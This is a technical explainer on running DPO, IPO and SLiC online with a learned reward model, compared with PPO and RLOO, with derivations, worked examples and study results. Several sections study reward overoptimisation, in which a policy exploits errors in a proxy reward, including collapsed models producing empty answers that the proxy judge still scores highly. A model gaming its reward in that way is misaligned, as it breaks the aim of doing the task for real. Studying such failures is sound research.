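# Running DPO and other offline preference methods online with a learned reward model: design choices, pitfalls and comparisons with PPO

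## Background: reward models, PPO and losses on preference pairs

In preference training, a language model learns from comparisons in which a person or another model has picked the better of two responses. This stage usually follows pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning on example answers. One widely used method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. In its original form, DPO needs only a fixed set of comparisons and an ordinary classification loss.

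The same loss also works on preference pairs created during training. The model generates new responses as it trains, and a learned reward model labels the better response in each pair. This form of online DPO takes its loss from the offline method and its reward model from earlier reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so it inherits weaknesses from both.

### Preference pairs and reward models

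A language model assigns each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words). This probability distribution over responses is called the policy, $\pi(y\mid x)$. Training keeps the policy close to a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the checkpoint from which preference training starts.

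A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano et al., 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The winner suggests a polite apology with a new date, while the loser suggests telling the professor that the student was busy.

The Bradley-Terry model connects such choices to a numerical score. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap:

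$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Zeng and colleagues show that the formula follows if a judge perceives each reward with independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape, and picks whichever reward looks larger. The model therefore treats disagreement among judges as noise around one common scale, and it cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

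To fit a reward model, developers typically take the fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train the whole network to minimise $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the recorded pairs. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the fit.

A learned reward model predicts human preferences imperfectly. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and it agreed with the human label on 71.3% of held-out pairs. A preference model that took both summaries as input together reached 73.2%. Some of the remaining disagreement is surely noise in the human labels, but the learned model's score is still only an approximation of human judgement. It is therefore called the proxy reward,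 to distinguish it from the gold reward, which is the judgement that an experiment treats as the truth.

### The KL-regularised objective

Reinforcement learning against a reward model raises the average proxy reward of what the policy writes, minus a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

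The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of policy to reference probability over responses sampled from the policy. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions are the same. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted per nat, so a lower $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its starting point to increase reward.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may lose diversity and settle on a few high-scoring answers. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that many developers have turned the penalty off when training models to reason on problems with checkable answers. The reward for these problems does not come from a model trained on preferences, so the first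 reason is weaker.

"Divergence" has two unrelated meanings in the literature. KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, and a policy can move far while still writing good text. Engineers also say that a run "diverges" when training breaks down. In one of Zhao and colleagues' set-ups, the loss fell as expected but the summaries kept getting longer, which is a failure to converge, not a measurement of KL. Calling the distance "drift" and the breakdown "training collapse" avoids confusing the two.

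### PPO and its relatives

The objective is an average over sampled text, and one cannot differentiate through the discrete choice of a token, so the usual approach is reinforcement learning. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) presented in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. In language-model training, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores each finished response, while the KL penalty is spread over the tokens. A separate value model predicts from each partial response how much reward is still to come. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ of a token estimates how much better the result was than predicted, and the update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO makes several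 passes over the same batch, so the policy moves away from the older version $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that generated it. To limit this movement, PPO computes the ratio $q_t = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ for each token and maximises $\min\big(q_t\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(q_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_t\big)$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, moving a token's probability more than 20% from its old value in the favoured direction doesn't increase the objective any further. On seven robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no clipping or other constraint, where 0 is the score of a random policy.

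PPO can require a lot of memory because it may keep four models loaded: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value model. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that many of PPO's components are unnecessary when the policy starts from a competent language model. In its experiments, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it made no meaningful difference to learning. The paper recommended REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019 and which needs no value model. RLOO samples $k$ responses to each prompt and judges each response by its reward minus the average reward of the other $k-1$. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also computes its baseline from the scores of a group of responses to the same prompt. The version in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) keeps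 PPO's clipping and puts the KL term directly in the loss, whereas RLOO includes it in the reward.

### From the objective to the DPO loss

DPO rests on the fact that the KL-regularised objective has an exact solution. The derivation takes five steps.

1. Divide the objective by $-\beta$, which turns it into a minimisation of $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$.

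2. Define $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise then equals $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Only the first term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

3. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$.

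4. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses and hopeless to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the gap.

5. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ by the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat{r}(y_w) - \hat{r}(y_l)\big), \qquad \hat{r}(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

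The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward model's score. This term is called the implicit reward, and it can be computed from a policy and its reference without training a separate network.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses the same probability, and one has a reward 1 higher than the other. By step 2, the optimal policy is then $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely to produce the higher-reward response. This factor is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original DPO code. The effect of a given $\beta$ therefore depends on the scale of the rewards.

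A gradient step on the DPO loss moves the policy in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat{r}(y_l) - \hat{r}(y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the implicit reward. The bracket raises the winner and lowers the loser. The factor in front is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks towards zero, without ever reaching it, as the gap grows in the right direction.

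RLOO with two responses per prompt has the same bracketed term. Its factor is half the gap between the two proxy rewards minus half the gap between the two implicit rewards. The update is therefore zero once the implicit gap equals the proxy gap, and at the start of training a pair with nearly equal proxy rewards produces only a small update. DPO with hard labels, which always mark the response with the higher proxy reward as the winner, ignores the size of the proxy gap.

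The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF share an optimum if the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences. It does not show that they follow the same path to that optimum, or that they produce the same policy after training on limited data. The DPO loss also constrains only the relative likelihood of the two responses, so the loss can fall while both responses become less likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports that several groups have seen this in practice, and that offline methods also get worse, as judged by an outside evaluator, when they are trained too far.

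### The IPO and SLiC losses

Several other losses fit the same mould. Write $\rho$ for the log ratio of the winner minus that of the loser, so that $\beta\rho$ is the implicit-reward gap. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that DPO and two rivals differ only in the function that they apply to this one number:

$$\text{DPO: } \log\big(1+e^{-\beta\rho}\big) \qquad \text{IPO: } \Big(\rho - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2 \qquad \text{SLiC: } \max(0,\ 1-\beta\rho)$$

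IPO (identity preference optimisation) pulls the gap towards a fixed target, so it also penalises gaps that are too large. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) designed it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* to address a flaw they found in DPO. If one response always beats another, the Bradley-Terry model can fit that only with an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability, however strong the KL penalty. Real preferences are rarely so certain, but small samples can make them look certain. A response that people prefer 80% of the time will win three comparisons out of three just over half the time, and most datasets contain only one label per pair. Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF partly avoids this problem because its reward model never fits the data perfectly, which keeps the gaps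 finite. The problem also applies to online training with hard labels, because they treat the preferred response as certain to win.

A fixed target also has a drawback. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) observes that the IPO target is set relative to the reference policy's own preference between the two responses. If the reference favours the loser by more than $1/(2\tau)$ in log-probability, a policy with zero IPO loss still assigns the loser a higher probability.

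SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses a hinge loss, which widens the gap between winner and loser until it reaches a margin and is zero beyond that. Unlike the version above, the original in *SLiC-HF* compares the raw log-probabilities of winner and loser without a reference policy, which avoids keeping a second copy of the model in memory. It also adds a term that rewards the policy for keeping a good target text likely. Later comparisons mostly drop this term and use the hinge on $\rho$, so the loss that "SLiC" refers to depends on the paper.

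The regularisation constants are similarly easy to misread. Tang and colleagues write the IPO loss as $(\beta\rho - 1)^2$, which has a target gap of $1/\beta$, while others replace $\tau$ with $\beta$ in the original loss and get a target of $1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the target gap is 10 in the first version and 5 in the second. A table that compares methods "at the same $\beta$" may therefore be comparing quite different strengths of regularisation. Even where the constants agree, logistic, squared and hinge losses restrain the policy differently because their shapes differ.

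### Three distinctions that often run together

People often use "offline", "off-policy" and "without a reward model" as if they meant the same thing. They are separate properties.

Offline training uses responses that were all generated before the first update. In online training, the policy generates new responses at every update, while in semi-online training it does so only once every several updates.

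A response is on-policy if it was sampled from the current policy, and off-policy if it came from an older or different model. Samples from the starting checkpoint are on-policy at the first update, then become more off-policy as the policy changes. Even PPO, which is known as an on-policy method, makes most of its updates on samples from a slightly earlier policy.

An explicit reward model is a separate network that scores responses, while the implicit reward is a property of the policy itself. Online DPO with a learned reward model uses both. The explicit model's scores determine which response in a pair is preferred, and the DPO loss then fits the implicit reward to that preference.

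| Set-up | When the responses arise | Who wrote them | What labels or scores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a public dataset | before training | often other models | people or another model |
| SLiC with sampling and ranking | before training | the starting checkpoint | a learned reward or preference model |
| Online DPO | at every update | the current policy | a learned reward model |
| PPO | every round | the current or a slightly older policy | a learned reward model |

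*SLiC-HF* shows why it is useful to separate the source of the responses from whether training is online, because it varies the source while training stays offline. Zhao and colleagues trained one summariser directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries, and another on samples from its own starting checkpoint, ranked by a learned preference model. The first beat the human-written reference summaries in 82.9% of cases and the second in 86.2%. The first summariser's outputs kept getting longer during training, so its figure comes from a checkpoint chosen partway through. The difference is only suggestive, because the preference model that ranked the second summariser's training pairs also judged the results, so the percentages measure proxy reward.

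### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold and a proxy reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was designed to avoid judging a policy by the same reward it was trained on. It measures overoptimisation (also called reward hacking), in which the proxy reward used for training keeps rising while the gold reward used for evaluation stalls or falls. Collecting enough human labels to measure this would have been too expensive, so a large reward model provides the gold reward instead.

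Their gold model had 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response always labelled the winner, and trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy alone, using either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They plotted both the proxy and gold scores against the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Typically, both scores rise at first, then the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

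Later researchers adopted this design, which matters more here than the 2022 numbers, which come from GPT-3-era models. Two of the original findings still affect how to read such plots. In the PPO runs, a stronger KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL. It only made the run converge earlier, much like stopping training sooner, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. PPO also moved much further in KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, from which they concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. KL can grow through changes unrelated to the reward, and a small, targeted change to the policy can alter its behaviour a great deal.

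The design also misses any mistake that the gold model and the proxy share, because a policy that exploits it scores well on both. The gold model is itself a learned model, and in the original study it belonged to the same family as the proxies.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the same method at larger scale in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, to study how much drift a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of gold-labelled comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the permitted drift in nats. By that formula, ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more nats of useful drift. Their experiments used best-of-$n$ and a direct reweighting of the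 reference policy, so the fit may not hold for PPO or online DPO. But in the simplified mathematical model behind the formula, the upper limit on the gain applies to any policy that learns about the gold reward only through those $M$ comparisons. That includes a policy trained online with a frozen proxy, because the new pairs the proxy labels do not increase $M$.

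## How an offline loss is run online, and the choices this forces

Offline DPO reads its preference pairs from a file, which fixes in advance which responses to compare and how certain each label is. When running DPO online, the practitioner has to choose both.

### The training loop

```
Inputs: prompts, a starting checkpoint, a frozen proxy r,
        the number of samples K, beta, a learning rate

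 1. Set the policy and the reference policy to the starting checkpoint.
 2. Repeat for T updates:
 3.     Draw a batch of prompts.
 4.     For each prompt x, sample K responses from the current policy.
 5.     Score each response with the proxy: s_k = r(x, y_k).
 6.     Form one or more pairs from the K responses.
 7.     Use the scores to name a winner and a loser in each pair.
 8.     Treat the labelled pairs as fixed data and compute the DPO loss.
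 9.     Take a gradient step on the policy.
10.     Optionally, move the reference policy towards the current policy.
```

Putting a different loss in line 8 gives online IPO or online SLiC.

The policy affects the loss through the responses it writes and the probabilities it assigns to them, but only the probabilities contribute to the gradient. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) defines online DPO with a stop-gradient operator, which treats the sampling as constant during differentiation. Differentiating through the sampling as well would add a term that makes high-loss pairs rarer. Training could then reduce the loss by making the policy generate more pairs it already ranks correctly, without improving its responses. Even with the stop-gradient, the training loss is a poor gauge of progress because each update measures it on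 different pairs.

Many implementations depart from line 9 by taking several gradient steps on each batch of samples. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses four, which strictly speaking makes its runs semi-online.

### Hard labels and sampled labels

Suppose the two responses in a pair have proxy scores $s_1$ and $s_2$. With a hard label, the higher-scoring response is always the winner. With a sampled label, the winner is drawn at random, and response 1 wins with probability $p = \sigma(s_1 - s_2)$, just as it would under a Bradley-Terry judge if the proxy scores were the true rewards. Whether training has an endpoint depends on which type of label line 7 uses.

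Write $g$ for the implicit reward of response 1 minus that of response 2. Averaged over the random label, the DPO loss on this pair and its slope are

$$\ell(g) = -p\log\sigma(g) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-g), \qquad \ell'(g) = \sigma(g) - p$$

The slope is zero when $\sigma(g) = p$, which means $g = s_1 - s_2$. The average gradient widens the gap between the two responses when $g$ is below this value and narrows it when $g$ is above. If the implicit gap equals the proxy gap for every pair, the implicit reward is the proxy reward plus a constant. The policy is then the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, which is also the optimum of the KL-regularised objective. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO optimum doesn't depend on how often each response is sampled, as long as every response has some chance of appearing and the labels follow a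 Bradley-Terry model. If the labels don't follow that model, the optimum depends on the sampler, even with unlimited data.

Hard labels set $p = 1$. The slope is then $\sigma(g) - 1$, which is negative at every gap, so the loss on the pair keeps falling as the gap grows and no finite policy minimises it. A larger $\beta$ only reduces the log-ratio gap needed to reach a given loss. A loss of 0.01 on one pair requires an implicit gap of about 4.6, which is a log-ratio gap of $4.6/\beta$, or 1.15 nats at $\beta = 4$, 4.6 at $\beta = 1$ and 46 at $\beta = 0.1$.

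Azar and colleagues demonstrated this on a toy problem with three responses and one recorded comparison for each pair, which together ranked the responses in a strict order. They trained for 18,000 steps and ran each setting with ten random seeds. DPO always ended with all the probability on the top response, whatever the strength of regularisation.

Shi and colleagues connect sampled and hard labels by multiplying the score gap by a constant $m$ before converting it to a probability, so that $p = \sigma(m(s_1 - s_2))$. By the argument above, the optimum becomes the reference reweighted by $e^{mr/\beta}$, the same as plain sampled labels would give with the coefficient $\beta/m$. As $m$ goes to infinity, the labels become hard and the effective coefficient goes to zero. Shi and colleagues describe this limit as common practice in iterative DPO and use $m = 4$ and $m = 1$ in their own experiments.

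Hard labels also discard information in the proxy scores. A gap of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance of winning, which a hard label rounds up to 100%.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The proxy ranks A and B correctly but badly overrates C, which the reference policy rarely produces.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
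| Proxy reward | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Gold reward | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With sampled labels and $\beta = 1$, the unnormalised weights are $0.5e^1 = 1.36$, $0.4e^2 = 2.96$ and $0.1e^4 = 5.46$. Dividing each by their sum, 9.77, gives the probabilities in the second row below.

| Policy | A | B | C | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.70 | 1.30 | 0 |
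| Sampled labels, $\beta = 1$ | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 2.98 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Sampled labels, $\beta = 4$ | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 1.94 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| Hard labels, any $\beta$ (limit) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.00 | 0 | 2.30 |

Sampled labels let $\beta$ control how far the policy moves from the reference, but they don't prevent overoptimisation. At $\beta = 1$ the proxy reward rises by 1.28 while the gold reward falls by 0.56, even though DPO is working exactly as derived. At $\beta = 4$ the policy stops close to the reference and keeps most of the gold reward. With hard labels, raising $\beta$ to 4 only delays the move to C. When the loss on the pair of B and C has fallen to 0.01, the ratio of C's probability to B's has grown by a factor of about 100 at $\beta = 1$, but only about 3 at $\beta = 4$. If training continues, both policies keep moving towards producing only C.

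On-policy sampling slows the last part of this move. Once C has 99% of the probability, only about 2% of randomly drawn pairs contain two different responses, and a pair of identical responses has no gradient. A real run also stops after a fixed number of updates. With hard labels, much of the effect one might attribute to $\beta$ therefore comes from the learning rate and the stopping time.

Gold reward falls immediately in this example because C starts at 10%. If the reference gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, gold reward would start at 1.48, rise to 1.56 at $\beta = 1$ and drop to 0.95 at $\beta = 0.5$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern of rise and fall in 2022. Gold reward rises at first because the policy learns to prefer B to A, and falls later because C, the rare mistake, becomes much more likely.

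Sampled labels only restrain the policy if $\beta$ is large enough relative to the range of the proxy's scores. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, note that practitioners often set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$, even sampled labels would leave A and B with a combined probability of less than one in a hundred million.

### A finite target, and ways to use the margin

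IPO has a finite optimum even with hard labels because its target for the log-ratio gap is fixed at $1/(2\tau)$. For two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, one of which always wins, Azar and colleagues show that the optimal policy chooses the winner with probability $\sigma(0.5/\tau)$. This is 62% at $\tau = 1$ and approaches 50% as $\tau$ increases, so a larger $\tau$ keeps the policy closer to the reference.

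With three responses the targets conflict. At $\tau = 1$ each gap should be 0.5, but the gap between C and A is the sum of the other two, so all three can't be 0.5. IPO's solution is a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears. If the pairs in the example come from the reference policy, the formula of Azar and colleagues gives probabilities of 0.38, 0.47 and 0.15. If they come from the current policy, the endpoint shifts slightly to 0.38, 0.46 and 0.16. The gold reward is 1.32 in the first case and about 1.30 in the second, compared with 1.25 for sampled-label DPO at $\beta = 4$, at about the same drift of 0.03 nats.

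IPO does better here because it ignores the proxy's large lead for C over B, and that lead is wrong. If C had deserved its score of 4, ignoring the lead would have been a handicap. The same goes for any method that uses hard labels. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) proves more generally that when a deterministic rule builds the pairs from a ranking, two scoring functions that rank the responses alike produce the same pairs and therefore the same DPO objective.

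There are several ways to put the size of the gap back into the loss. One is to weight the two possible labels by $p$ and $1-p$, which gives the same average gradient as drawing the label at random, with less noise. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports that earlier work with a separate reward model did this, with $p = \sigma(s_1 - s_2)$. Its own method scales the gradient instead, leaving it almost unchanged when $p = 0.95$ and making it small when $p = 0.55$. Scaling reduces the influence of near-ties, but it doesn't by itself stop the implicit gap from growing, because the gradient keeps the same direction. Other losses fit the implicit gap directly to the proxy gap, which researchers at NVIDIA have tested with a true and a learned judge.

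### How many samples, and which pairs

With $K = 2$ responses per prompt there is only one pair to label, but a larger $K$ gives $K(K-1)/2$ possible pairs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes labelling either one pair or all of them as common practice. When a reward model scores all the responses, the highest-scoring one is usually paired with the lowest. *DCRM* (2025) calls this the conventional method and proposes choosing the pair that does best on a separate measure of pair quality. A larger $K$ also requires generating more responses, which *BEACON* (2025) tries to reduce by varying $K$ between 3 and 16 from prompt to prompt instead of always drawing 16. It also drops any prompt whose responses all get the same score, since equal scores give no basis for a label.

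Pairing the best response with the worst makes the label more likely to agree with the gold reward. If the gold reward and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the label agrees with the gold reward 75% of the time for two random responses and nearly 99% of the time for the best and worst of 16.

The same selection also favours errors. A response can score highest because it is good or because the proxy overrates it, and under these assumptions the two contribute equally. On average, the proxy overrates the highest-scoring response by 0.40 when there are 2 responses and by 1.25 when there are 16, and it underrates the lowest-scoring response by the same amounts. Gold reward rises as fast as the error in this calculation, so the selection still helps.

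A larger $K$ helps less when the errors are concentrated in a few unusual responses, like C in the worked example, because it brings these rare errors into training much sooner. The reference policy writes C only 10% of the time, but C is the top-scoring response in 19% of samples of 2, 34% of samples of 4 and 81% of samples of 16.

How a developer combines several scores can matter more than how many responses they draw, because it changes the ranking used to build the pairs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* compared two rules for building 4,000 pairs from the same pool, with the same base model and training recipe. One rule applied a hard gate, and the other added the component scores with equal weights. The policy trained on the gated pairs met the target on 31.1% of single samples, compared with 13.4% for the policy trained on the equal-weight pairs. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school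 math problems, the two rules gave nearly identical signals, and the policies scored 64.7% and 64.2%.

### Whether the winner or the loser matters more

Pan and colleagues varied the winning and losing responses separately. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to sort several responses to each prompt into five quality levels, then trained with ordinary offline DPO on pairs drawn from different levels. On the UltraFeedback prompts, when they kept the worst response as the loser and raised the winner's quality from low to best, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model, rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the best response as the winner and varied the loser, the win rate only ranged from 33.6% to 36.5%.

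A larger gap between the two responses also seemed to help, but mainly because pairs with large gaps tend to have better winners. When Pan and colleagues kept the winners the same and widened the gap by changing the losers, the win rate rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. This suggests that increasing $K$ helps mainly by finding a better winner. They also cite earlier work in which pairing the best response with a random one did about as well as pairing it with the worst.

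Their main theoretical result about online training concerns a hybrid, in which the winners are fixed in advance and only the losers come from the current policy. They prove that for small $\beta$ the gradient is approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the distribution of the fixed winners. The first term is the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning on the winners, and the second is a weak KL penalty. The losers drop out because of a standard identity. If a response comes from the policy itself, the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is zero, since raising the probability of some responses must lower that of others. When $\beta$ is small, the factor in front of the DPO gradient is close to one half for every pair,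 so the losers' contributions nearly cancel.

The experimental results agree fairly well with this. On UltraFeedback, the hybrid reached 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, and plain fine-tuning on the same winners reached 35.8%. On a smaller dataset, the hybrid reached 19.0% and plain fine-tuning 18.7%. Scores on four other benchmarks differed by less than a point.

Not all online DPO amounts to supervised fine-tuning. In the loop above, both responses come from the current policy, so every sample is either a winner or a loser. With one random pair per prompt, the identity implies that the average gradients for winners and losers add up to zero, so they contribute equally to the update at the start of training. The offline results need the same caution because many of the winners in those datasets came from other models and could be better than anything the starting checkpoint would write, while an online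 winner can only be as good as the best of $K$ samples from the policy.

### Active selection against random selection

If labels are expensive, it seems sensible to collect them for the most informative pairs. Oh and colleagues compared one method of choosing such pairs in online DPO with random selection. The method first picks the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its responses. From these prompts, it selects the pairs with the largest implicit-reward gap in either direction.

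Oh and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters for 625 steps, on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges that labelled the pairs were a small, weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one trained for safety (Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5. The judge that labelled a policy's training pairs also scored that policy against its starting checkpoint, so the win rates measure proxy reward. As an independent check, they measured the change in average accuracy on standard benchmarks. The table gives some of the harmlessness results, averaged over three random seeds.

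| Judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |

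Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of judge, model and task. It was also much faster, taking 9 seconds for one cycle of sampling, selection and updating, compared with 181 seconds for the active method. The DPO gradient may partly explain the win rates. It is nearly zero when the policy already ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, and selecting for a wide implicit gap will pick many such pairs along with the badly ranked ones.

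Oh and colleagues see protection against training collapse as one possible use for active selection. In the last row of the table, the benchmark change under random selection was −9.6 points with a standard deviation of 15.9, as would happen if one run in three collapsed and the others were fine. The active runs in that row were stable. But the protection isn't reliable. On UltraFeedback with Skywork as the judge, active selection lost more than 9 points on average with two of the three models, about as much as random selection did.

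A win rate from the training judge is not enough to detect a collapse. As Gemma-2B trained against Beaver, its average response shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 steps and 4 after 300. From step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the proxy win rate was above 70%. With DeBERTa as the judge, a Llama model answered a question about what naphthalene does with a remark about a rigged election. Whether selection is active or random makes little difference if the judge scores such answers higher. The weak reward model caused most of the severe losses on the harmlessness task.

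The study covers only one active selection method and no model above 7 billion parameters, but it is still good evidence that random pairs are a strong baseline for online DPO, which a new selection method should have to beat with the same amount of compute.

### Samplers that reach the optimum faster

Instead of using active selection or random pairs from the current policy, an online method can draw the two responses in a pair from different distributions. Shi and colleagues studied how quickly DPO approaches its optimum in this case. They used a simplified setting with a short list of possible responses, rewards between 0 and 1, exact gradients and Bradley-Terry labels, and measured error as the difference between the true reward gap and the implicit reward gap over all pairs.

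When both responses come from a uniform distribution, the error after $T$ steps is at most $0.588^T$. This is linear convergence, meaning that each step removes at least a fixed share of the remaining error. Shi and colleagues also construct an example with three responses in which uniform sampling can't do better than a linear rate. They then mix uniform pairs with pairs in which one response is sampled in favor of high rewards and the other in favor of low rewards. The bound becomes $0.5^{2^T-1}$, so the error roughly squares at each step. After five steps, the bounds are 0.07 for uniform sampling and less than one in a billion for the mixture. Pairs with large reward gaps have gradients that are too weak because the logistic curve is flat there, and the mixture compensates by sampling these pairs more often.

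The mixture requires the true rewards, so Shi and colleagues also analyse a version that uses the policy's implicit reward instead, with a bound of $0.611^{2^T-1}$. For language models, they approximate this version by combining the next-token scores of the policy and the reference. The combination pushes one response away from the reference and keeps the other between the policy and the reference. With noisy gradients, which is the realistic case, the error is guaranteed to shrink only to a level proportional to the noise.

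The experiments tested the method over three rounds of training on two sets of prompts, and used the same reward model to label the pairs and evaluate the results.

| Source of the pairs | Win rate, Safe-RLHF | Win rate, Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Shi and colleagues' mixture | 80.7% | 84.4% |

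Sampling from the current policy instead of the reference policy added 4.5 to 5 points, more than switching from the current policy to the mixed sampler did. On the second set of prompts, the mixed sampler beat plain on-policy sampling by 0.9 points, which is less than the variation between seeds.

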